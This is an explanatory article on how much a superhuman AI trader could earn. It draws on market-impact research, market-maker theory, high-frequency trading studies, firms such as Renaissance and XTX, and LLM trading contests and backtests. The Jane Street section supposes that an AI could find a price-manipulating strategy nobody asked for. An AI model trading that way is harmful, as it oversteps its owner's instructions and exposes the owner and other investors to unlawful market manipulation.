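- **Better prices at the start.** The first part of an order trades before most of the price change has happened. If the price change builds up as a square root too, the average cost is only two-thirds of the amount assumed here, and the profit is 2.25 times as large.

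*Beyond the square root* (2014) reports consistent deviations from the square-root law for very small and very large orders. *Crossover from linear to square-Root market impact* (2018) used about 8 million large orders and found that impact becomes proportional to size when an order is less than about a thousandth of the volume traded while it is being executed. Orders that small relative to volume cost less than the square-root law implies, but they can't earn much.

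Very large orders also seem to have slightly less impact than the law predicts. This would help a rich AI, but *Order flow and price formation* (2021) attributes it to a likely selection bias. For example, traders may give up on large orders when the price moves against them, so the orders they complete look unusually cheap.

A huge trader could change the market enough to make past estimates useless. *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) argues that the cost of trading depends on the pattern of a trader's own orders. A strategy that looks very profitable under a fixed rule for trading costs could therefore change the market so that the rule no longer holds. Nobody has data on a single trader who accounts for a tenth of all US share trading every day.

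Trading too much can turn even a correct forecast into a loss. In the simple formula, an order more than 2.25 times the best size loses money, because moving the price costs more than the forecast earns. Hey and colleagues found that a modest mistake about the shape of the impact curve can also cause a loss. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) tested a trading strategy in a simulated market. The strategy's profit kept rising with the size of the position it could hold when its orders didn't affect prices, but levelled off or fell beyond a certain size when they did.

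### Who would trade with a superhuman forecaster?

Every purchase needs a seller. The square-root law describes how sellers respond to ordinary traders, but sellers would probably be more careful if they thought the buyer was a superhuman AI.

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 how market makers protect themselves. Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability, and some traders know which. The others buy or sell at random. A market maker sells at one price and buys at a lower one, and the gap is called the spread. Each time someone buys, it becomes more likely that the share is worth $110, so a market maker who wants to break even has to ask for more than $100.

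If 10% of the traders are informed, the market maker sells at $101 and buys at $99, so an informed trader makes $9 a share and an uninformed one loses $1. If half are informed, the prices are $105 and $95, and an informed trader makes $5. At 90%, the prices are $109 and $91, and the gain falls to $1.

The informed traders' total profit is highest when they make up half of the market. If 100 people trade one share each, 10 informed traders make $90 in total, 50 make $250, and 90 make $90. An AI that took over most of the trading would therefore reduce its own income. The example understates the reduction because it assumes that uninformed traders keep trading however much they lose. In practice, many would leave as the spread widened, which would raise the informed share and widen the spread further.

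A participant in the debate about the 2% claim thought this would be only the first stage. The AI would profit from short-term trading until people became afraid to trade for anything except long-term reasons, and then it could collect the spread on every remaining trade. A trader that forecasts better than anyone else would make a very good market maker, since it would lose less to informed traders. But its income would be limited to what people were willing to pay to trade, and a rival that charged less could take the business.

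Milgrom and Nancy Stokey went further in 1982 and concluded that, under their assumptions, new private information leads to no trade at all. Suppose an AI offers to buy a share for $100. The owner knows that the AI would make this offer only if it expected the share to be worth more than $100, so the offer is a reason not to sell. The same reasoning applies if the AI raises its bid to $105.

This no-trade theorem needs strong assumptions. Traders must be rational, have started with the same beliefs, and have no other reason to trade, such as needing cash or wanting to reduce a risk. They must also all know this about one another. In practice, people sell shares to buy houses, pension funds sell them to pay pensions, and many investors overrate their own judgment. An AI could profit from all of them. But the theorem shows that its income would depend on other people's needs and mistakes, and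 would shrink if people who had a choice stopped trading with it.

Even a trader with complete knowledge of the others might not be able to take all the money out of a market quickly. In *Limited profit in predictable stock markets*, Rothenstein and Pawelzik (2018) simulated a market in which each trader forecasts returns with a simple rule based on past returns, then trades shares for cash. After every step, a new trader with a random rule replaces the poorest one. They then added an ideal trader that has unlimited money and knows everything about the market, including how its own order will change the next price.

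This ideal trader could take on average less than 1% of the market's cash in one step with 1,000 participants, and less than 0.1% with 20,000. Its average profit was 56% lower when the researchers removed the poorest participants than when they replaced participants at random, though with a wide margin of error.

Rothenstein and Pawelzik call these profits very limited, but each comes from a single step. If a step were one day and the ideal trader could take 0.1% of the remaining cash each time, it would have about 22% of the cash after a year. The simulation cannot show whether that would happen, because the researchers cancelled each of the ideal trader's orders before the next step, so the other participants never became poorer or learned to avoid it. The simulation did show that the most a trader with perfect knowledge could earn from one order became a smaller share of the market's cash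 as participants were added.

### How large is the pool?

Together, the investors in a share market own all of it, so before costs they earn the market's return on average. If one of them beats the market, the others must fall behind it by the same amount in total. The most an AI could make from better forecasts therefore depends on how much other investors would lose before they changed their behaviour.

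Investors have put up with substantial costs in the past. The economist Kenneth French estimated in 2008 that, between 1980 and 2006, investors in US shares spent an average of 0.67% of the market's value each year trying to beat it. This is how much more they paid in fees, expenses and trading costs than they would have paid to invest passively. If the US market is worth $60 trillion, the same percentage is about $400 billion a year.

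French's estimate measures what people paid to try to beat the market, including the salaries of analysts and brokers, rather than what successful traders won. Cheaper trading and the growth of index funds have probably lowered the percentage since then. The estimate is still a useful guide to how much money better forecasts could take out of the market, because it shows what investors kept paying for decades.

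Another way to estimate how much better forecasts could take out of a market is to add up hedge funds' alpha, the part of their gains beyond what they would earn for bearing market risk. If hedge funds manage $5 trillion and earn an average alpha of 2%, they take about $100 billion a year from other investors. Both numbers are assumptions, and 2% may well be too high. An AI could win this money only by displacing the funds that earn it now or by finding people who would lose even more.

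On these rough figures, a forecaster who was right 75% of the time about every US share could take a large part of the existing pool. The $750 billion a year for perfect foresight looks unsustainable, because other investors would have to lose 1.25% of a $60 trillion market every year, almost twice the share that French measured, on top of the costs they already pay.

However, investors might be slow to notice that they were losing money to an AI. Suppose a fund loses one percentage point a year to a better-informed AI, and its annual return is normally about five points above or below the market's. It would take about a century of results to show clearly that the loss was more than bad luck. Some investors who did notice would still have to sell because they needed the money. So an AI could perhaps collect a large sum over many years without driving everyone else out of the market.

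Trading in other countries' shares, bonds, currencies and commodities would increase the total, perhaps several times over. But other people's losses would still limit the AI's yearly income, so it could not keep earning the same percentage on an ever larger fortune. At $100 billion a year, the AI would need 30 years to make the $3 trillion that it would supposedly make in three years by earning 2% a day.

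## What have algorithmic traders earned, and how?

Several firms make billions of dollars a year by letting computers trade, though none is known to have made close to $100 billion in a year. Some rely mainly on reacting faster than other traders, some rely mainly on predicting prices slightly better, and many do both. Their results are the closest thing to a test of what an AI trader could earn, because some of the best firms have used machine learning (programs that find patterns in data) for years.

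### Front-running, anticipation and speed

Strictly, "front-running" means trading ahead of a client's order that one knows about, though people often use the word for all fast trading. Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy a million shares at about $50. The broker first buys 20,000 shares for itself. It then carries out the client's order, which pushes the price up to $50.30, and sells its own shares for a gain of about $6,000. The client pays more as a result. The United States, the European Union and most other large markets forbid front-running.

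A trader without clients may lawfully trade on a guess about what others are about to do. If small orders to buy the same share keep arriving every few seconds, a program may infer that somebody is splitting up a large order, and buy before the rest of it arrives. Many traders also buy shares that are about to join a well-known index, because index funds will soon have to buy them. In both cases the trader uses only information that anyone could see. An AI would probably be good at anticipating trades this way.

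The law becomes less clear when traders influence the prices they profit from. In July 2025 India's market regulator accused Jane Street, a large American trading firm, of pushing a share index up and down to profit from options on it. The regulator ordered the firm to hand over about $570 million while the case continued. Jane Street denied the charge and described its trades as ordinary arbitrage. An AI that found a similar strategy could expose its owner to similar legal action, even if nobody had asked it to manipulate prices.

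Acting first on public news is also lawful. When a company publishes its profits, anyone may trade on them at once, and the fastest reader gets the best price. For high-frequency traders, the news is often a price change on another exchange.

### A race between two exchanges

Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it. Latency arbitrage means profiting from a price difference so obvious that the fastest trader gets the money.

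Suppose a share trades on exchanges A and B, and on both of them a trader can buy it for $100.02 or sell it for $100.00. A large buyer on exchange A then takes every share on offer up to $100.08, and the best price at which a trader can sell there rises to $100.07. On exchange B, a market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at the old price of $100.02. The race then goes like this:

1. The market maker sees the change on A and sends B a message cancelling its offer.
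2. Several trading firms see the same change and send B orders to buy the 1,000 shares.
3. Exchange B deals with messages one at a time, in the order it receives them. If the cancellation is first, the offer disappears and nobody makes anything.
4. If a trading firm's order is first, the firm buys 1,000 shares at $100.02 and sells them on A at $100.07. It makes $50 before fees, and the other firms get a message that their orders have failed.

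No firm in this race predicted anything or had secret information. Even if all the firms had identical computers, the exchange would have to process one message first, and its sender would win the $50. Market makers know they will lose some of these races, so they charge everyone a slightly wider spread.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied a race of this kind to profit from price gaps between two investments that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. According to a Richmond Fed summary of the study, a typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms' heavy spending on speed meant that somebody took the profit sooner, but the amount available stayed the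 same. The study valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

They argued that exchanges could end the race by collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at once at a single price. In the example, several firms would then want the market maker's 1,000 shares at the same moment and would have to outbid one another, so most of the $50 would go to the market maker. Profits from speed therefore depend on rules that the exchange or its regulator can change.

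### How much is speed worth?

The best measurement comes from Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*. Most market data record only successful orders, so they can't reveal races between traders, because the losers don't appear. The paper uses all the messages sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large British companies over nine weeks in 2015, about 2.2 billion in total, including failed attempts to trade.

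The study found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for a typical company in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest London-listed companies. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than a rival's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races made up about 22% of all trading in these shares.

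The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner, and nine in ten were worth less than about £7. In roughly one race in five, the winner would have had a loss at the market price one second later. At £2 a race, a firm that won every race in all hundred companies' shares would make about £27 million a year.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that latency arbitrage was worth about £60 million a year in the British share market and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The global figure assumes that other markets resemble London's, and it ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. It leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, so the full amount is larger. Still, an AI that won every such race worldwide would earn less in a year than the trader making 2% a day would have to earn in a few hours once its account reached $3 trillion.

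A few firms take most of this money. In London, the six most active firms won 82% of the races. They also lost 87% of them (a race can have several losers), so even these firms were often too late.

In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) examined why some firms earn much more than others. They followed 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. The median firm took in 6,990 kronor a day (about $900), and a firm at the 90th percentile took in 61,354 kronor (about $7,900). These figures are revenue before the cost of computers, staff and exchange fees, but adjusting for estimated fees hardly changed the pattern.

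The difference in earnings depended on a firm's speed relative to the others, not its absolute speed. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, so a firm that would have led easily in 2010 could have been well behind by 2014 at the same speed. The fastest firms earned more because they caught more of the opportunities, not because they earned more on each krona they traded.

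Fast firms might have earned more because they were also better run, so Baron and his co-authors looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered traders a faster connection. Only some firms became faster, and their performance improved compared with the rest. The leaders' share of revenue did not shrink over the five years, although new firms kept entering. The newcomers were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

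An advantage in speed can last for years if a firm keeps spending to stay ahead. Trading on it can also be very safe. Investors often measure safety with the Sharpe ratio, the yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by its yearly volatility. The American share market's long-run ratio is about 0.4. In *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2012) calculated an average of 9.2 for 31 high-frequency firms that traded one S&P 500 futures contract. A firm with that ratio would lose money in about one month out of 250 if its returns followed a bell curve.

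The same 31 firms together made just over $29 million that month, an average of less than $1 million each. Their returns look very high partly because fast traders hold each position only briefly and so need little capital. More capital would not have given them more opportunities to profit by trading first.

Virtu, a high-frequency trading firm, told investors in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Its chief executive said at about the same time that only 51–52% of its trades made a profit. The two statements are compatible. If every trade is an independent bet of the same size with a 51.5% chance of winning, a firm needs to make only about 11,000 trades a day to expect just one losing day in 1,238.

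A very intelligent AI would not necessarily win these races. The winners react in microseconds by running simple rules on specialised hardware, and a large AI model that takes even a hundredth of a second to respond would be thousands of microseconds too late. The AI might design better rules or hardware, but its owner could then win only a share of the existing few billion dollars.

### Medallion and the value of being right 51% of the time

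Algorithmic traders have earned more from prediction than from speed. The most successful example is the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, the firm that James Simons built with mathematicians and computer scientists. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after fees. It made more than $100 billion in trading profits over that period.

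The gap between Medallion's returns before and after fees is large because its fees were unusually high. From 2002 they were 5% of the money invested and 44% of the profits. By then the investors were mostly Renaissance's own staff, so much of this money moved between people in the same firm. The return before fees is the better measure of how well the computers traded.

In a review of Zuckerman's book for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling says Medallion searched past prices for patterns that tended to repeat, then made a huge number of trades that lasted a few days or less. After trading costs, these bets succeeded only 50–51% of the time. Profiting this way appears to contradict even the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis, which rules out profits from past prices.

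Kling also gives the standard reply that Medallion might have been lucky. If thousands of people toss coins, somebody will get ten heads in a row. Among thousands of funds, one will probably beat the market for many years without any skill, and journalists will write about that one.

Luck could easily explain the record of an investor who became famous for a few large bets, but it is a much less plausible explanation for Medallion's. Robert Mercer, who helped run Renaissance, put the firm's success rate at 50.75%. Over a million independent bets, a coin-tosser's success rate would typically be within 0.05 percentage points of 50%. Mercer's figure is 0.75 points above 50%, or 15 times that deviation. Medallion's trades weren't fully independent, but even if they were equivalent to only 100,000 independent bets, luck would be a very poor explanation. However, the success rate comes from Renaissance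 itself, which weakens this argument.

Medallion is the strongest evidence in finance for the weak form of the claim about AI. Computers found a large edge in public prices that other traders had missed, and kept it for three decades. But the fund's history is good evidence against the strong form, because Renaissance could not make the fund grow. It stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the last outsiders' money by 2005. It then kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out the profits, since larger trades would have moved prices too much.

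At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years if the owners could reinvest everything. A fund that stayed at $10 billion and earned the same rate would make about $66 billion over the same period, or about 4% as much.

Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, which accept much more money and hold their positions for longer. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while these other funds lost roughly 20–30%. One year does not prove much, especially a pandemic year. But Renaissance evidently couldn't transfer Medallion's edge to the larger funds, even though it had the same kind of researchers and good reason to protect its reputation.

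Some of what the owners kept came from a tax advantage rather than from forecasting. Renaissance used options that allowed it to treat short-term trades as long-term investments, which the United States taxes at a lower rate. The tax authority said that this had saved Simons and others $6.8 billion, and in 2021 they agreed to pay up to about $7 billion to settle the dispute. Kling points out that such a tax advantage could also have made some trades worthwhile for Renaissance but not for its competitors.

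### How predictable are share prices for machine learning?

Renaissance keeps its methods secret, so academic studies are a better guide to what machine learning adds. The best-known is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020) by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu. The study tested various kinds of program on data covering nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016, including 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size and recent returns. The programs learned from earlier years and then forecast the next month's returns in later years.

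The best program, a neural network, explained about 0.4% of the variation in individual shares' monthly returns, which is roughly the same as being right about the direction 52% of the time. That was still enough for a useful strategy. The researchers simulated buying the tenth of shares with the best forecasts each month and selling short the tenth with the worst. Before trading costs, this strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 when larger companies were given more weight and 2.45 when every company was given the same weight.

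This difference means that much of the predictability was in small companies, whose shares few people trade, so even a modest order moves the price. *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023), by Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker, found that excluding the smallest companies or those in financial distress considerably reduced the profits from such programs. Profits were also much lower outside periods of unusual market volatility, and realistic trading costs reduced them further, because the programs' forecasts change often and require a lot of trading.

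The machine-learning programs still identified mispriced shares. Some of the gains persisted in recent years and came from buying shares, which is easier than selling them short. But the remaining gains, which are the ones that matter to someone who wants to invest billions, are far smaller than the headline results.

Both studies are backtests, or trials of a strategy on past data. The computers of 1987 could not have run these neural networks, which is partly why the profits were still available. This supports the argument that a more capable AI would find patterns that today's programs miss. It also means a backtest overstates what the same program would earn now, when many funds use similar ones.

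The academic programs' task was also harder than Medallion's in one respect, because they made one forecast a month for each share, while Medallion could make new bets every day or every hour.

### What trading firms' accounts show

XTX Markets, which the mathematician Alex Gerko founded in London in 2015, is probably the firm that most resembles an AI trader today. It uses machine learning to forecast prices in shares, currencies, bonds and commodities. According to City AM's *Alex Gerko's XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025*, the firm has fewer than 200 full-time staff and tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that also train AI models.

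Chmiel (2026), in *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*, examined the 2025 accounts of XTX's three main British companies. The companies reported a combined profit after tax of £1.71 billion (about $2.3 billion), a third more than in 2024. Their combined revenue was £3.93 billion, but this may count some money twice because one of the three earns its money by charging related companies for technology. The profit figure is therefore more reliable.

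XTX, a successful user of machine learning, says it trades about $250 billion a day. If that is right, its British companies kept about $36 for every $1 million the group traded. Such a small margin on such a large volume is roughly what the theory of small edges predicts.

The owners also take most of the money out. XTX's technology company made a profit of £1.69 billion in 2025, equal to 289% of its net assets at the start of the year, and paid £1.78 billion in dividends. Related companies do the actual trading, so the 289% is not a return on trading capital. But XTX probably could not have reinvested a further £1.78 billion in trading at anything like its usual return, because the owners would then have had good reason to leave the money in.

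Optiver, a Dutch market maker, shows the same pattern, and its figures are easier to interpret. It began 2025 with €4.9 billion of its own capital and made a net profit of €1.77 billion, a return of about 36%. By the end of the year its capital had grown by only 12%, so most of the profit had left the firm.

Other trading firms are larger. A year earlier, Global Trading's *XTX Markets' profits skyrocket in 2024* called XTX a "minnow" among algorithmic traders. The American firms Jane Street and Citadel Securities took in about $20.5 billion and $9.7 billion from trading in 2024, before staff pay and other costs. Both are private and don't publish full accounts, so the press got these figures from what the firms told lenders and investors. Jane Street's income can also change quickly. It took in about $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

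None of these firms publishes how much it earns by making markets and how much by forecasting. FX News Group's *XTX Markets sees Revenue rise 44% in banner 2025 topping £3.9 billion* reports that XTX wants to expand both its trading on its own account and its service of quoting prices to other firms, but gives no figures for either.

Market making and forecasting are also hard to separate in practice. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $99.98 and to sell one at $100.02. If its program predicts that the price will rise by 3 cents in the next minute, selling at $100.02 would lose money on average. So the firm raises its prices to $100.01 and $100.05. It will then buy more shares and sell fewer, and if the forecast is right, it will profit from the rise as well as from the spread. An accountant could not tell how much of the profit came from forecasting.

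In Baron and colleagues' Swedish data, a typical firm did about half of its trading by volume by accepting other people's prices and the rest by waiting for others to accept its own. The fastest firms did better at both. They acted quickly on new information, and they lost less to better-informed traders when they quoted prices.

Any income algorithmic traders earn from quoting prices is limited by what other investors will pay to trade, so a better AI would mostly take that business from existing market makers.

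### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The firms above all survived, so their accounts overstate what automated trading earns on average. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares until August 1, 2012, when its computers lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

According to the American securities regulator, Knight had written new software for its eight order-handling servers, but a technician forgot to install it on one of them. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using years before but never deleted. On the server the technician missed, the signal switched the old function on again. The function was supposed to keep sending small orders until it had filled a customer's order, but it no longer detected when the order was complete.

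Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the server turned 212 customer orders into millions of trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

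The loss was far larger than what high-frequency firms typically make from a good forecast, because nothing stopped the program from repeating its mistake. A more intelligent system might have detected that it was buying high and selling low. But an AI that trades fast enough to profit from small edges can also lose money faster than its owner can react. Limits that prevent this, such as a maximum position, also reduce what the AI can earn when its forecasts are right.

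### When AI researchers tried trading

If general skill at building AI were enough to beat the market, the leading AI laboratories would probably have done it. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, made a serious attempt. In December 2015 its leaders began discussing a partnership with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. They planned a project called DeepTick to apply AI to financial trading.

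DeepMind later decided to continue alone. More than 20 researchers and engineers worked on the project. Former employees told journalists that financial markets were difficult even for AI, though one recalled that the system sometimes outperformed the market in simulations. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, was more interested in scientific problems, and the project gradually ended without a product.

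The good simulation results are weak evidence of an edge, since the system apparently never traded real money. It only "sometimes" beat the market in simulation, and a system with no skill would also do that. But the project's end does not show that the approach had failed, because the laboratory's head gave it little priority.

Money would have been useful to DeepMind, though. It spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses in the five years to 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year. A trading business as profitable as XTX is now would have covered that. If DeepTick had looked likely to become one, closing it would have been expensive, even for a company that expected to earn more from AI in other ways.

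Three former DeepMind researchers who worked on poker-playing AI founded EquiLibre Technologies in Prague. Poker is closer to trading than chess is, because players must act without seeing one another's cards. EquiLibre uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A news summary, AllMind AI's *The DeepMind trio who built a poker AI, are now making money*, reports that investors have valued the company at $500 million. Its programs trade billions of dollars of American shares a day, in partnership with the trading firm Tower Research Capital.

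EquiLibre says it has had "zero negative months" since it began. No outsider appears to have checked this claim, and it leaves out how much the company has earned and how long it has been trading. Such a record would be fairly normal for a good high-frequency firm. Virtu had one losing day in about five years, and the futures traders with a Sharpe ratio of 9.2 would expect one losing month in about 20 years. EquiLibre's $500 million valuation is less than a quarter of XTX's 2025 profit, so the company's investors do not seem to expect it to take over the markets soon.

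EquiLibre's founders also have a smaller technical lead over other traders than their background might suggest. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* describes researchers moving in both directions between AI laboratories and trading firms, including a few DeepMind scientists who joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. New PhDs in machine learning typically get $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year at these trading firms. Alex Davies, Jump's chief technology officer, contrasted forecasting prices with translating a language. He said nobody makes a language harder in order to confuse a translation program, but a trader who solved prediction and began using the solution would change the market, and the solution would no longer work.

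## Can today's AI models beat the market?

No public test has shown that general-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude can reliably beat the market, though several models have made large profits for a few weeks or months. These are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous amount of text. Unlike the forecasting programs built by XTX and Renaissance, they weren't built for trading, but they can read news, look up figures and place orders.

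### Why a good record proves little

Backtests, which try a strategy on past data, work badly for language models because their training data may include what happened next, a problem called look-ahead bias. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* gives the example of asking a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. The model was trained on text about the crash and the recovery, so its answer is little evidence of skill.

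Hiding the news from a model does not always stop it from using market events it remembers from training. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model only share prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The model still justified buying the Chinese chipmaker SMIC by citing a jump in the share price on October 18, a date not in the data.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a model only on events after its training ended, but that often leaves just a few months of data. They can also disguise the companies and dates, or have the model trade live and wait for the results.

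Live trading removes look-ahead bias but leaves the problem of luck. A rough measure of how far a record stands out from luck is its t-statistic:

t-statistic ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years of trading)

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, which a trader with no skill would reach only about 2% of the time. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, more than double the American share market's long-run ratio, needs about four years to reach that. The ratio would have to be about 2.8 in a six-month contest and about 10 in a two-week contest, which is higher than the average for the high-frequency futures traders in the previous section.

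Contests also have many entrants, and the winner gets the attention. If eight models with no skill traded independently, and each had a 5% chance of passing a test for skill by luck, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of them passed.

Language models add randomness of their own, because they choose their words partly at random. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran the same model repeatedly on the same market, changing only the number that starts these random choices. On average, two such runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart. A contest that runs each model once could easily rank one model above another because of this randomness alone.

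### Live trading contests

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, from October 18 to November 4, 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in contracts that follow the prices of cryptocurrencies. They could use leverage of up to 20 times and saw market data but no news. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%. Together the six lost about 28% of their money.

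The contest had looked like a success halfway through, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) compared these gains with the results of a program that traded at random, with similar leverage and at a similar pace. The random program did as well as the best model about 10% of the time, so the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do so is about 47%.

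Nof1 then ran four parallel contests lasting about two weeks, giving each of eight models $10,000 per contest. This time the models traded tokens that track the Nasdaq-100 index and the shares of large American technology companies. One contest had no special conditions, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one encouraged high leverage. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the models lost about a third of their capital.

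A trader with no skill should on average lose only the cost of trading, but leverage multiplies that cost. If a model uses ten times leverage and pays a 0.05% fee on each order, each order costs 0.5% of the account, and 80 orders use up about a third of it. In the contest where models could see their rivals' results, Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok 4.20 made 158 and gained about 35%, the best result of all.

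According to ForkLog (2025), Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, with an average gain of 12%. The other seven models therefore had only two profitable accounts out of 28. Grok's four profits are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because the same model traded the same few assets during the same two weeks. An earlier version, Grok 4, had lost almost half its money a few weeks before.

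Rankings also change a lot between contests. In a contest in American shares and funds that overlapped with Alpha Arena's first season, The Asset reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, gaining 4.8%. Qwen Max came last, losing 17.1%, although a Qwen model had won the cryptocurrency contest. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models traded mainly currencies for six weeks from April 2026. Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1% despite being one of the most active traders.

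The blog Flat Circle followed 11 contests of this kind. Bloomberg reports that each contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

The most impressive result comes from Rallies Arena, where models trade $100,000 of virtual money in American shares. *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數* (吳, 2026) reported in August that ChatGPT had gained 77.8% in six months, while the S&P 500 rose about 13%. Grok gained 60.7%, Claude 24.6%, Gemini 23.8% and DeepSeek 5.4%, while Qwen lost 28%. The report is secondhand and does not give the models' versions. The versions matter because Aigazine had reported earlier in the year that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were all losing money on Rallies, while Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead.

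index.vn (2026) describes how ChatGPT made its early gains. It received its virtual $100,000 at the start of March, put much of it into companies that supply AI infrastructure, and had not sold anything by late April, when the account stood at $139,005. This looks more like one successful bet on an industry than a series of good forecasts.

Luck could also explain a lead of 65 percentage points. Suppose the returns of such a concentrated portfolio typically differ from the market's by 40 points a year, or about 28 points over six months. A portfolio picked without skill would then get this far ahead about 1% of the time. The best of six such portfolios would do so about 6% of the time, and the best of 66 (eleven contests with six models each) about half the time.

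### A backtest with the names removed

Zhu and colleagues tested ten models over a much longer period. The models traded the 300 large Chinese shares in the CSI 300 index, using data from January 1, 2024 to April 10, 2026. The data cover 548 trading days, or about 27 months, though Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, calls it a 16-month test.

The researchers replaced each company's name with a label such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number. The models could use six tools to look up prices, compare shares and check their portfolios, and the software disguised names and dates in the tools' results too. It left returns and other figures unchanged, so any real patterns in prices remained. It also reshuffled the labels between runs.

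To check how well the data was disguised, they asked ten models to identify the companies and dates from it. The best model included the right company in its five guesses only 10.2% of the time. No model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

Disguising the shares changed how models traded. In one trial, Step-3.5-Flash received only a list of shares, with no market data. It traded and lost a little money when the list identified the shares, but kept everything in cash when the list showed only anonymous labels. The trades it did make were evidently based on information about the companies from its training.

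In the main test, each model began with 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and could buy shares but not sell short. Five of the ten beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues then separated each day's return on a share into three parts:

return = market part + style part + remainder

The style part is what shares with similar features earned that day. The researchers used nine features, including recent price rises, volatility and how easy the share is to trade. Suppose a share rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1% and shares with similar features gain 1.5% more than the market. That leaves 0.5%, so a portfolio with a tenth of its money in the share gets 0.05% of alpha from it. This measure is stricter than the usual formula with β because it also removes gains an investor could get by buying any group of shares with the same features.

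| Model | Return, median run | Return, average of runs | Part from market and style | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 51.8% | 51.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 70.3% | 71.0% | −0.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 53.3% | 58.0% | −4.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 48.6% | 56.0% | −7.4% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 33.3% | 47.0% | −13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 36.9% | 51.8% | −14.9% |
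| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 23.4% | 61.9% | −38.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 18.6% | 61.6% | −43.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 5.1% | 67.0% | −61.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −23.7% | 54.1% | −77.8% |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive alpha, but it was practically zero, at 0.2% over 27 months. Qwen's 85% return came entirely from a rising market and from holding the kinds of shares that did well. A single run can be misleading. GPT-5.5's median run gained 61%, but the average across its runs was only 37%, so at least one must have gone much worse.

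The four models with the worst alpha also traded the most. Their annual turnover was between 73 and 101, while no other model's was above 44.

Ordinary machine learning did about as well as the best language models. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 conventional programs on older price data, and the best of these gained 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02. Qwen gained slightly less, with a Sharpe ratio of only 1.13. The researchers did not publish alphas for the conventional programs, so their gains may also have come mostly from style.

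The test was seriously limited because the models had no news or company reports to read. The results are good evidence that these models could not pick shares from price data, but they provide little evidence of what the models could do with text.

Wang's backtest covers part of this gap. It tested six models in a rising market, a falling market and a crash, showing them each American news headline only after the minute it was published. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and the models' picks did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same industries.

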